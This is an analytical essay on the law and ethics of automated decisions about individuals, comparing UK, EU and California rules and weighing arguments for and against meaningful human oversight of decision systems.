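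This moves the UK from a human in the loop by default towards human review on request. It also gives some people more protection than the GDPR does, because the Act applies the same safeguards to decisions authorised by law.

California's privacy agency adopted its own rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must give notice before using it, explain its use on request and let people opt out. In many cases they do not have to offer the opt-out if they let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules do not apply to public agencies. SB 947 leaves the rules in place for employers they cover.

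The EU may loosen its own rule, though by less than the UK has. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The three exceptions would remain, but the article would state when organisations may automate a decision instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. At present a bank with plenty of loan officers may struggle to show that full automation is "necessary" for a loan contract, and the new wording would remove that difficulty. People would keep the right to obtain human intervention afterwards. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and either can insist on different wording.

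### What makes human involvement meaningful

The EU, the UK and California all need a way to tell real human involvement from a formality. The standard EU test comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017 and revised in 2018. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person carrying it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's results without actually influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

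The Dutch authority's consultation is the most detailed attempt to put this into practice. It covers what overseers know, how much work they have, how the interface presents the case, and how the organisation trains and monitors them. The authority stresses that the document is not a checklist and that which questions matter depends on context.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, lists seven signs of "quasi-automation", his term for human involvement that amounts to rubber-stamping. They concern time, qualifications, legal liability, support, adaptation to the system, access to information and agency. The table compares the official tests on the five points that matter most for a decision about an individual.

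| Question | EU guidelines | AP consultation | UK Act | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person change the outcome? | Required | Covered in detail | Not specified | Required |
| Are they competent? | Required | Covered in detail | Not specified | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| What do they look at? | All relevant data | Also facts the algorithm lacks | Not specified | The output and other relevant information |
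| Do they have enough time? | No set standard | Covered under workload | Not specified | No set standard |
| Do they sometimes overrule it? | Must have actual influence | Asks how they can go against it | Not specified | No set standard |

The UK Act is less detailed by comparison and leaves the specifics to later regulations. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. A government can therefore update the test as technology changes, or weaken it, without a new Act.

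Having the authority to override an algorithm means being free to use that power in practice. The Dutch authority imagines an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and instructs both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to favour policyholders too often. The assessors could formally approve any claim, but their instructions would discourage approvals.

Competence includes being confident enough to disagree with an algorithm's score. In another of the authority's examples, an interviewer doubts a job applicant's leadership qualities, but an algorithm has rated the applicant 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer's impression comes from experience and is hard to explain, whereas the score looks precise. An interviewer who didn't know how the algorithm produced the score could easily give it too much weight.

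The data test has grown stricter. Under the first version of the EU guidelines, which Wagner quotes, overseers were to consider "all the available input and output data". The revised wording refers to all relevant data, which can include information the software never received. The Dutch authority gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person lives at a protected address. Software might treat the gap as suspicious, but an overseer who can phone the person will learn the reason. The authority warns that if overseers cannot look beyond the algorithm's data, the decision may still count as solely automated.

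No regulator has set a minimum review time, and it is hard to see how one could. A claim that depends on a single payslip may need half a minute, while one that involves irregular earnings and a recent separation may need an hour.

The overruling test is the easiest to measure, but it is also the easiest to misread. Wagner thinks that overseers should change outputs "on a regular basis", and that those who rarely disagree with the machine probably lack agency. But an overseer of a very accurate system should rarely disagree with it, so a low rate of overruling is suspicious only if it is low relative to the number of errors the system made.

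### The official who confirms 99% of outputs

Suppose an official at the welfare agency handles the model's draft decisions on housing benefit, confirms 99% of them and spends less than a minute on each. In an eight-hour day she gets through at least 480 claims and changes about five.

Those figures alone don't show how well she oversaw the model. If an audit of the 480 claims found five errors, and they were the same five that she changed, her oversight was excellent. If the audit found 24 errors, she caught at most five and let at least 19 through. To tell which is the case, a regulator would need someone to redo a sample of the claims without seeing the model's answers.

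The time she spends on each claim is stronger evidence against the agency. She can read a summary in less than a minute, but she can hardly study bank statements, a tenancy agreement and a letter about a change in circumstances. Unless most of the claims are very simple, she is not considering all the relevant data, whatever her authority and training. The agency could improve its position by showing that she settles easy approvals in seconds and takes much longer over refusals, a difference that would not be visible in the average.

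If the agency can show none of this, EU regulators would probably treat the decisions as solely automated. The agency would then need a law that authorises automated decisions on the benefit and contains suitable safeguards. Without such a law, each refusal it sent would breach Article 22.

In the UK, the same finding would have milder consequences. The agency could usually continue if it told claimants about the automated decision and let them reach a human and contest the result. It would face tighter limits if the files included medical evidence, which housing claims from disabled people often contain.

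California's privacy rules would not cover a public agency, but a private lender whose staff worked the same way would have to show that they analyse the output and other relevant information. That would be hard to show for staff who click "confirm" 480 times a day.

If an outside company ran the model and sent the agency a score for each claimant, *SCHUFA* would also be relevant. A confirmation rate of 99% is good evidence that the official draws strongly on the score. The case involved a contract, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to public benefits, but the gap in protection would be much the same. UK courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it.

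### Can a token human take a system outside the rules?

A rule that applies only to solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a human who changes nothing. Wagner argues that existing rules regulate either human or machine decisions but overlook decisions that combine the two, so a company can escape safeguards such as the right to an explanation by involving a person.

His cases show how little that person may contribute. EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, according to a figure he cites from the border agency Frontex. When software flags passengers for a search, he thinks officers are very unlikely to ignore the flag, though in theory they can. Facebook's outsourced moderators had a few seconds for each image. The arrangement can also harm the human in the loop, since a police officer may be personally liable for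 a search that the software in effect ordered, while its developers face no comparable liability.

Wagner proposes extending the rules on full automation to quasi-automated decisions. EU regulators had already moved in this direction through interpretation, writing in their guidelines that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The EDPS likewise recommends a presumption of automation, though as good practice and not as a legal interpretation. Some duties, such as the EU AI Act's oversight requirements for high-risk systems, do not depend on the word "solely" and apply whether or not a person makes the final decision.

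Courts have also refused to accept an organisation's claim of meaningful human involvement without proof. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it did not convince the court that their part was much more than symbolic, so the court treated the decisions as solely automated. A lower court had accepted Uber's account, so the result depended largely on how much proof the judges demanded.

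These answers close the loophole in theory, but they depend on someone examining what the overseer did. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that affected people cannot see the human in the loop and have no individual right to be told about that person or to gain access to them. For example, a claimant who receives a signed refusal cannot tell how long the official spent on it.

For this reason, Lazcoz and de Hert would make human involvement part of an organisation's duty to demonstrate compliance instead of relying on individuals to enforce it. They would use the data protection impact assessment, a risk analysis that the GDPR requires before an organisation starts high-risk processing. The welfare agency would have to set out in advance what its officials should do, then keep collecting evidence that they do it, including override rates, time per claim and repeated samples. A weakness is that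 the agency writes the assessment itself and does not usually have to publish it, so a regulator would still have to ask for it.

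## What are the arguments for keeping humans at the core of decisions?

Laws that give people a role in decisions rarely explain why. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, notes that legal scholars widely agree that humans should stay in control of automation. Some give practical reasons, such as the need for a human who can be held liable when something goes wrong. Others treat human involvement as indispensable in itself but say little about why.

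At least five arguments could justify keeping humans at the core of decisions. They are based on the dignity of the affected person, the need for someone to be responsible, the legitimacy of public power, the chance to contest a decision, and the skills people lose when they stop deciding. Advocates often cite several of them together, but the arguments support different human roles.

### Dignity

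The dignity argument is about how an institution treats people while it decides about them, so it can apply even when the outcome is correct. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some decisions affect a person's life so seriously that whoever makes them owes that person consideration as an individual.
2. Considering someone as an individual means understanding what the decision would mean for them, and a data record cannot fully capture this.
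3. A machine can process the record, but it cannot understand what the decision would mean for the person.
4. Therefore, a human must consider the person before such a decision takes effect.

The Catholic Church has developed this argument further than most institutions. Pope Francis warned in 2023 that nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, applies the argument to medicine, stating that decisions about a patient's treatment must always remain with a human.

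His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, to AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to industrial labour, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). A US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) report on the launch, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), quotes a description of Christianity's most original contribution to the debate as the belief that people are always more than what they achieve and what their "data profiles" contain.

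That is a strong version of the second premise. A secular defender could make the weaker claim that files leave things out, such as the reason a tenant fell behind with her rent. An agency might answer the weaker claim by collecting more data, but no amount of data would be enough if there is always more to a person than their data profile.

The argument supports a strong human role, and it favours having a person decide each claim over having a person approve the system's decision. An approver with 72 seconds for each claim has time to sign it but hardly any time to consider it. A review months later may correct the outcome, but by then the agency has already refused the claimant without anyone considering her case. The argument has much more force against automatic refusals than against automatic payments, because it is hard to see how paying someone what she asked for wrongs her.

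An obvious objection is that human bureaucracies also process people without considering them. Lazcoz and de Hert connect the European rules on automated decisions with a fear of dehumanisation that the legal scholar Daniel Solove illustrated with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. In the novel, people, not computers, run the authority that arrests Joseph K. and will not reason with him.

Defenders can reply that an official who ignores a claimant fails in a duty that she could have met and a model never could. The difference is real in principle, but it does little for a claimant whose only alternative to the model is an official with a minute for each file. The argument therefore counts against automation mainly where an agency would give its staff time to consider people, and elsewhere it mostly supports hiring more staff.

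### A human right to a human decision

If dignity entitles people to human consideration, the law could recognise this as a human right. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, proposes judging candidates for new human rights by the three kinds of justification that earlier ones received: moral claims, an analysis of the problem that weighs costs and benefits, and broad political support.

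In a shorter article from the same year, *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany concludes that the right to a human decision is well on its way to recognition. As a human right, it would differ from the rights in an ordinary data protection law in three ways. Everyone would have it, nobody could lose it through their status or conduct, and states would have to protect people from companies that infringed it.

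One moral argument legislators make for keeping humans at the core of decisions appeals to dignity. They argue that algorithms lack empathy and replace human beings with their "data shadows". They also worry about discrimination, arbitrary use of power, weak accountability and the affected person's inability to take part.

Shany finds versions of the right in several regions, but they give people different things:

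| Instrument | What it gives the affected person | What it requires of humans |
|---|---|---|
| French data processing law, 1978 | Protection from certain decisions about human conduct that rest solely on automated profiling | Some part in the decision |
| EU Data Protection Directive, 1995 | A way to opt out of automated decisions with legal or significant effects | Some part in the decision for those who opt out |
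| Convention 108+, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, 2018 | A right to have their views taken into account before a significant, solely automated decision | Not clear |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | A right to an explanation, and to reject a solely automated decision with a significant impact | Some part in a new decision for those who reject the first |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 (not binding) | A way to opt out in favour of a human alternative | A decision for those who opt out |

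Shany acknowledges that the content of the right is not yet settled and that it may end up as a ban, an opt-out or a right of appeal. The name "right to a human decision" is stronger than most of the texts, which generally restrict only decisions that software makes alone. The dignity argument requires more than this restriction.

Political support is the weakest part of Shany's case for a right to a human decision, because legislators who invoke the right rarely claim that countries broadly agree on it. He expects this to change as more countries adopt such laws. An African Union convention with a version of the right entered into force in June 2023, with 15 states. By the end of that year, 31 of the 38 states needed to bring Convention 108+ into force had ratified it. The right has spread beyond Europe, but these figures don't show that governments agree on what it contains. Some scholars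 also reject the goal. Aziz Huq, for example, would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

### Responsibility

If no person considered the claimant's case, it may also be unclear whom to blame for a wrongful refusal. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible only for what they sufficiently control. To have that control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.

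Responsibility is easy to assign for ordinary machines. A user who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn while in use do not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible, and calls this the responsibility gap.

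He thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its moral practice and its laws. He did not conclude that people should make these decisions themselves, and he also rejected human checking as a general solution. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to verify every diagnosis.

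In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers could not predict the choice, the commanding officer did not control it, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Because of this gap in responsibility, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

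That premise is harder to defend outside war. Societies already accept some accidents for which nobody is to blame, and Matthias notes that they share the cost through taxes and insurance. The premise is more plausible when the state deliberately imposes something serious on a person, such as a prison sentence or the removal of a child.

Requiring human approval may not close the responsibility gap. Sparrow accepts that it would avoid his dilemma for a while, but he also describes a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire by relying on a computer that labels aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, the pilot made the final decision but lacked the knowledge that would make it fair to blame him. A caseworker who approves a refusal after reading only the model's summary is in much the same position.

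In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator nearest a failure to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that the operator takes the blame and the technological system is protected. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Koulu recounts that operators took the blame for both, although the causes included the systems' design and the way people and machines interacted.

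Requiring a signature can therefore make things worse, because it appears to close the gap in responsibility while shifting blame to someone who could not have prevented the harm. The responsibility argument supports approval only if the approver has the information, time and authority to reach a different answer, which makes approving very close to deciding.

The main alternative is to place responsibility on those who chose to deploy the system. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check".

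Sparrow had already objected that it is unfair to punish commanders for choices they did not control. Punishing them is less unfair if they agreed beforehand, but they are then more like people who guarantee a debt than people who did wrong.

The alternative works better for a benefits model than for Sparrow's imagined aircraft. Managers cannot know which claimants the model will wrongly refuse. But if tests show that it wrongly refuses about 60 a month, and the managers use it anyway, they have chosen to accept roughly that many errors. Matthias considers such statistics unhelpful because they cannot rule out an error in a particular case. This seems too strict. The owner of a factory that pollutes a river is responsible for the resulting illnesses even if he could not have predicted who would fall ill.

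Managers usually cannot tell a particular claimant why the agency refused her. Matthias writes that responsibility can mean being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs, or deserving blame or praise. It may be enough for senior staff to set the terms and answer for the result if the aim is to have someone to blame. But if the claimant is also owed an explanation, someone has to look at her case, at least when she asks.

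### Legitimacy

Explanations matter most when the state makes the decision. According to the legitimacy argument, officials may exercise power over people only if the law authorises them and they can give reasons that the public can assess. If nobody can explain why a model produced its output, a decision based on it lacks legitimacy, however accurate the model is. Koulu quotes the legal scholar John Danaher, who says that legitimate procedures "must allow for human participation in and comprehension of" how they reach decisions. The argument applies to welfare agencies and courts, but not to private lenders.

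The case for a strong rather than a weaker human role depends on the software. Matthias contrasts programs built from explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct, with neural networks, whose stored information people can only infer by testing them. A simple program might refuse every applicant whose income exceeds a limit set by parliament. The reason for each refusal is clear, and elected representatives chose the rule. For such a program, a weaker role is enough, in which people set the terms and answer for the result.

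When a neural network scores claims on a hundred variables, an official has to supply the reasons, and they have to be the actual reasons for the decision. If she sees "refuse" and then writes "insufficient evidence of need", she has justified a decision that the model reached in some other way. The argument therefore requires her to decide the case herself, or to approve the model's decision only after examining the case independently.

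Koulu doubts that human control achieves this in practice. She examined three EU texts from 2018 and 2019: the European Commission's AI strategy, the expert group's ethics guidelines and the Commission's communication on human-centric AI. She worked backwards from the solution they propose, human oversight, to the problem they take for granted.

Koulu found that the EU texts describe AI systems as active agents that learn, act and may manipulate people, but barely mention the developers and organisations behind them. Presenting technology as the threat makes a human overseer look like the natural defence. Koulu traces this opposition between humans and machines to a list published in 1951 by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which divided tasks into those humans do better and those machines do better. Later researchers found that people are poor at monitoring automated systems, but the EU texts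 do not take this into account.

Koulu concludes that the policy focus on human control is "insufficient and misguided", and suspects that the human is there mainly to make automation look legitimate. She also thinks policymakers like human control because creating a right to oversight and having developers build it in is much easier than debating who holds power over these systems.

Her study is limited because it analyses the wording of three non-binding texts and, as she acknowledges, assumes that oversight often fails in repetitive monitoring.

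A defender of the legitimacy argument can accept much of Koulu's critique, because an overseer who only makes a decision look legitimate does not satisfy the argument either. Koulu does not dismiss the link between people and legitimacy, which she thinks reflects how law works, since law recognises decisions only from humans and from organisations it treats as persons. She adds that many decisions come from processes inside organisations, so there may never have been one official who knew all the reasons. This weakens any comparison between an opaque model and an official who can fully explain a decision.

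### Contestability

The contestability argument holds that people must be able to get a wrong decision changed. To do this, they may need to raise something the system's designers did not expect. Only a person can recognise such a point and act on it, so a person must be available to hear the challenge. For example, a model might refuse a claim because it counted a loan for a funeral as income. A claimant who knows this reason can challenge it, but if the form has no field for loans, resubmitting it will produce the same refusal.

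Lazcoz and de Hert trace this reasoning to the European Commission's preparatory work for the 1995 directive. The grounds for human intervention included letting people contest decisions about them and making organisations responsible for their data processing. Koulu also cites the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, who wants to protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable" about a person. Contesting a decision is one way for people to bring up what the system could not measure.

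This argument supports human review on request, but it does not require a person to take part in the first decision. A reviewer who had no part in that decision may be easier to persuade than the caseworker who approved it. But a reviewer who cannot be persuaded is no better than the form, so the reviewer must be free to change the decision.

Language models weaken the claim that only a person can respond to an unexpected point. A model could read the claimant's letter about the loan, find the relevant sentence and produce a different decision. Defenders of the claim can reply that this shows only that the letter affected the output, and that irrelevant wording might have done the same. But an agency could test whether irrelevant wording changes the model's decisions, and irrelevant details also sway human reviewers.

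A more durable reply is that a public body should be slow to give software the power to set a rule aside. Some claimants dispute the rule rather than the facts, for example by arguing that an income limit was never meant for someone who has just fled a violent partner. The agency could perhaps let a model correct factual mistakes and send disputes about the rules to a person. People would still review cases on request, but fewer of them.

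Review on request also does not help people who never complain. Koulu discusses "contestability by design", a proposal by the legal scholar Marco Almada to build people's rights into the system from the start instead of relying only on later review. For instance, a housing benefit system could show claimants which deposits it had counted as income and let them correct the list before it made a decision.

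### Competence

Reviewers also need the skill to tell when a machine's decision is wrong. The competence argument is that people keep this skill by practising and may lose it if automation takes the practice away, so they should go on making some decisions themselves.

Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 work Koulu summarises, observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to do the rest, which often means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Automating the easy part of a job can thus make the difficult part harder. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) warn in *AI4People* that deskilling in fields such as medical diagnosis and aviation could be dangerous if AI malfunctions or someone attacks it. They give no data for this, but later medical research provides some.

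*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after.

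The result fits the idea that doctors came to depend on the AI, but does not prove it. The study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so changes in workload or the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors' performance would have recovered or declined further.

The competence argument supports having a person decide only some cases. A caseworker could stay in practice by deciding one claim in ten without seeing the model's answer, while the model handled the other nine. Approving the model's answers would be poorer practice, because she would start from an answer instead of working one out. The agency could also use her decisions to check the model, since an audit depends on people who can judge a claim independently.

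One objection is that losing a skill may not matter if a machine does the task better, as with long division and calculators. Another is that staff could stay skilled by practising on old files, as pilots train in simulators, without deciding real claims.

Whether a lost skill matters depends on how often the machine fails and what happens when it does. A faulty update could affect every claim at once, and the agency would need many people who could take over that day. Those who fear that people could gradually lose influence over society as a whole have a greater worry still. Training staff on old files can address much of the problem, though the files may not reflect new rules or new kinds of fraud.

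Deciding real claims for practice can also harm claimants. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of claims and caseworkers are wrong in 8%. If caseworkers decide 100 claims a month to stay in practice, about three more people each month will get a wrong decision than if the model had decided those claims. The agency could avoid some of these errors by running the model after the caseworker has decided and having a second person review the claims on which the two disagree.

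## What are the arguments for requiring less than a human decision?

Suppose again that a model gets 5% of housing benefit claims wrong and caseworkers get 8% wrong. If the law requires a caseworker to make every decision, 30 more people in every 1,000 will get a wrong decision than if the model decided. The strongest argument for weaker human roles is that a rule meant to protect claimants would harm those 30 people.

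Four arguments support weaker roles. Each combines an empirical premise, which evidence could confirm or refute, with a moral premise, which it could not.

| Argument | Empirical premise | Moral premise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The system makes fewer errors than people do on this task | Getting the right decision matters more than who makes it |
| Consistency | The system treats like cases alike more often than people do | The outcome should not depend on which official opens the file |
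| Scale and speed | People could not decide in time | The harm from waiting is worse than the harm from extra mistakes |
| Allocation of attention | Human attention prevents more errors in some cases than in others, and someone can tell which | An institution may give some people less attention so that others get more |

### Accuracy

Most people who apply for a benefit want the right answer, and if a system gives it more often than a person does, requiring a human decision makes them worse off. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

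The empirical premise is easy to check for pipes, because someone can dig them up, but harder to check for decisions about people. Huq cites an estimate by Richard Berk and colleagues that machine forecasts could cut the share of released domestic violence defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. But a court sees only what people do under the decision it made. If it demanded cash bail from someone, it cannot observe how that person would have behaved if released without bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

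Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, addressed the problem with a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In roughly half of the 1,900 or so hearings analysed, the judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores arrestees on age and criminal history. The tool never decided alone, so the researchers calculated a range for how well it would have done. It tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because following it alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended if released without bail.

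That trial tested a simple scoring formula in one county. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but that analysis dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on criminal courts and found mixed results in comparisons of algorithms with people. They also found that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods, not machine learning. Advocates of automation therefore have to establish the accuracy premise separately for each tool and task.

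Even a system that is better on average can be worse for some people. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 housing benefit claimants have steady wages and 100 have irregular earnings. Among claimants with steady wages, the model gets 18 decisions wrong and caseworkers get 63 wrong. Among those with irregular earnings, the model gets 32 wrong and caseworkers get 17 wrong. The model makes 50 errors in total and the caseworkers make 80, but a claimant with irregular earnings is nearly twice as likely to get a wrong decision from the model. An agency that published only overall error rates would not reveal this.

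"Better" also assumes an agreed measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that always predicts good behaviour is right more than 95% of the time. Such tools usually produce a probability, and someone has to decide whether a 20% or a 45% risk counts as high. A lower threshold catches more reoffenders but also flags more people who would not have reoffended. Choosing one therefore requires a judgement about how many people it is acceptable to detain wrongly to prevent one crime, which data cannot settle.

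In some fields, people disagree about what a right answer would be. A program once correctly predicted 75% of a set of US Supreme Court rulings, while legal experts predicted 60%, but its better forecasts don't show that it would have decided the cases better. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often leave out factors that are hard to quantify, and that this changes the nature of the decision. If so, a comparison of error rates may measure performance on a different task from the one people used to do.

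### Consistency

Two claimants in the same position should get the same answer, but when humans decide, the answer can depend on which official handles the case, and perhaps on how tired that official is. Huq cites research by Daniel Chen and Jess Eagel in which the factors relevant to the case explained only about a third of asylum outcomes. The rest may not all be arbitrary, since judges may properly respond to things the researchers didn't record.

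A model is also easier to test for bias than a caseworker. An agency can submit the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's name or postcode, and see whether the answer differs. It can't do this reliably with a caseworker, who would remember the first file and may be unaware of her own bias. The agency can also correct a model once for all future claims, whereas retraining 200 caseworkers takes longer and works less reliably. This advantage is greatest for fixed scoring formulas, because a language model may react to small differences in wording.

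However, a consistent system repeats its mistakes. If it counts funeral loans as income, it does so for every claimant who has one until someone notices. If the agency checks for errors, it may find one repeated error sooner than many scattered ones.

Two identical files may also belong to people in different situations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the information an algorithm receives from what only a judge can see, such as remorse. Judges also react to details of little relevance, such as a defendant's demeanour. A system that ignores both will be more consistent, but whether it is fairer depends on how much of the ignored information was relevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that tools can overestimate women's risk of reoffending when they treat women like men.

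Testing can reveal a disparity without showing how to fix it. Huq notes that the most common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once. If an agency wrongly refuses the same share of eligible claimants in two groups, for instance, a refusal may still be more likely to be wrong in one group than in the other. Someone has to make a moral choice about which inequality matters more.

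### Scale and speed

A bank has a second or two to block a suspicious card payment. If an employee had to approve every payment, cards would be too slow to use in shops. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as examples of systems that have to act before a person could. He concludes that they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use, which is work people do before and after the system acts.

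Sometimes, though, the need for speed is a choice. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader could react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Physics determines how fast an airbag must open, but trading firms and exchanges choose how fast to trade and could slow down. That humans can't keep up is therefore a weak argument for leaving them out of trading.

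The need for speed may also apply to only part of a decision. The bank has to block the payment immediately, but it doesn't have to close the customer's account that afternoon. Software could block the payment, and an employee could decide about the account the next day.

Similarly, a large caseload can make human consideration expensive without making it impossible. If each of the 1,000 housing benefit claims needs 45 minutes, the agency needs 750 hours, or about five caseworkers working full time for a month. A government may reasonably prefer to spend the money on housing, but it has then decided that human consideration is not worth its cost.

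Making decisions cheaper can also lead the state to make more of them. Huq accepts that relying entirely on machines lowers the cost of using state power, and that requiring a human decision can slow its use. An agency that can send debt notices at almost no cost may pursue people it would once have left alone. But the requirement would delay benefit payments as well as debt notices, so whether the delay is desirable depends on the kind of decision.

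### Allocation of attention

Even an institution that values human judgement has a limited amount of it. If caseworkers spend equal time on every claim, they spend most of their time on claims the model would have decided correctly.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) treats automation as a problem of dividing work between people and an algorithm. It starts from two simple arrangements, one in which the algorithm decides everything and one in which people spend equal effort on every case. It then looks for a better arrangement by sorting cases based on how well a person and the algorithm would each be likely to handle them. The algorithm could therefore keep a difficult case if people would do even worse, while people could take an easier one on which they have an advantage.

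In the housing benefit example, the model would decide the 900 claims from people with steady wages and caseworkers would decide the other 100. The model would make 18 errors and the caseworkers 17, a total of 35. That is fewer than the 50 errors the model would make if it decided every claim, or the 80 the caseworkers would make, even before the caseworkers use the time saved to study the difficult claims more closely.

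This depends on the agency telling the cases apart. If 40 of the 100 claims with irregular earnings look routine and stay with the model, it will get about 13 of them wrong, and the total number of errors will rise to about 41. The arrangement still produces fewer errors overall, but it serves claimants worst when their difficulties don't show up in the data. The agency could look for these claimants by having caseworkers decide a random sample of the claims that seem routine.

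Another way to choose which cases get human attention is to let people ask for it, but those who ask may not be those who need it most. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical case in which mainly wealthy parents object to their children's low grades, although the grades are correct. Fallible human reviewers might raise some of these grades, which would increase the total number of errors.

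There is also a moral objection that the 900 claimants get less human attention than they otherwise would, without being consulted. If every claimant is owed individual consideration, the agency cannot make up for denying it to one person by giving more to another. This objection matters less if the model can only pay claims and has to send possible refusals to a caseworker.

### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine decision

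The four arguments could justify automating particular tasks. Huq, an American law professor, goes further and rejects a general right to a human decision. He is concerned with decisions in which the state gives people benefits or uses coercion against them. He considers four possible justifications for the right and finds that none of them supports it in general:

- **Accuracy.** He thinks machines will often make fewer errors on tasks that either a person or a machine could do. Where they make more, the state should improve them.
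- **Participation and reasons.** People want to take part in decisions about them and to give reasons. Huq doubts that this interest is a secure basis for a general right to a human decision.
- **Individual treatment.** Critics say that machines judge people by statistics about others. But governments already rely on population-wide evidence for rules such as compulsory seat belts, and a machine can also receive evidence about the individual.
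- **Effects on society.** Automation may concentrate power in governments and large companies. Huq doubts that scattered individuals could correct this by demanding human decisions, and prefers to tackle the concentration of power directly.

He also rejects the claim that machines are always harder to understand than people. Nobody can see directly into an official's mind either, and the reasons she gives may not be her real ones.

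Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq's use of "calibrated" is broader than the statistical one, which means that predicted probabilities match outcomes. For example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk of reoffending would go on to reoffend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few studies of criminal risk tools report even statistical calibration.

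The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a demand for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, which makes it sound as if each person could insist on a correct result. Psyche presents the claim more narrowly, as a right to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument. Even a good instrument makes mistakes, so people could lose their homes because of one without this right being violated.

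A case in Huq's own article is difficult for this view. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one found the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq could reply that fixing the badly designed check would help everyone it might wrongly flag, but Taylor also needed her own refusal reversed, and a better tool for future applicants would not have reversed it. The law can require both a well-tested tool and a person who can correct its mistakes.

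Individuals would also struggle to enforce Huq's right. A claimant can explain why refusing her claim was wrong, but she would need data on thousands of other claims to show that the model was badly calibrated. In practice, a regulator or an organisation bringing a case for many claimants would have to show this.

Huq would not let machines decide everything. He excludes decisions for which there is too little past data or nothing suitable to predict, as when nobody has a good measure of job performance. He also excludes decisions that call for ethical judgement. A rule that lets an agency waive an income limit when applying it would be "unreasonable" probably calls for such judgement.

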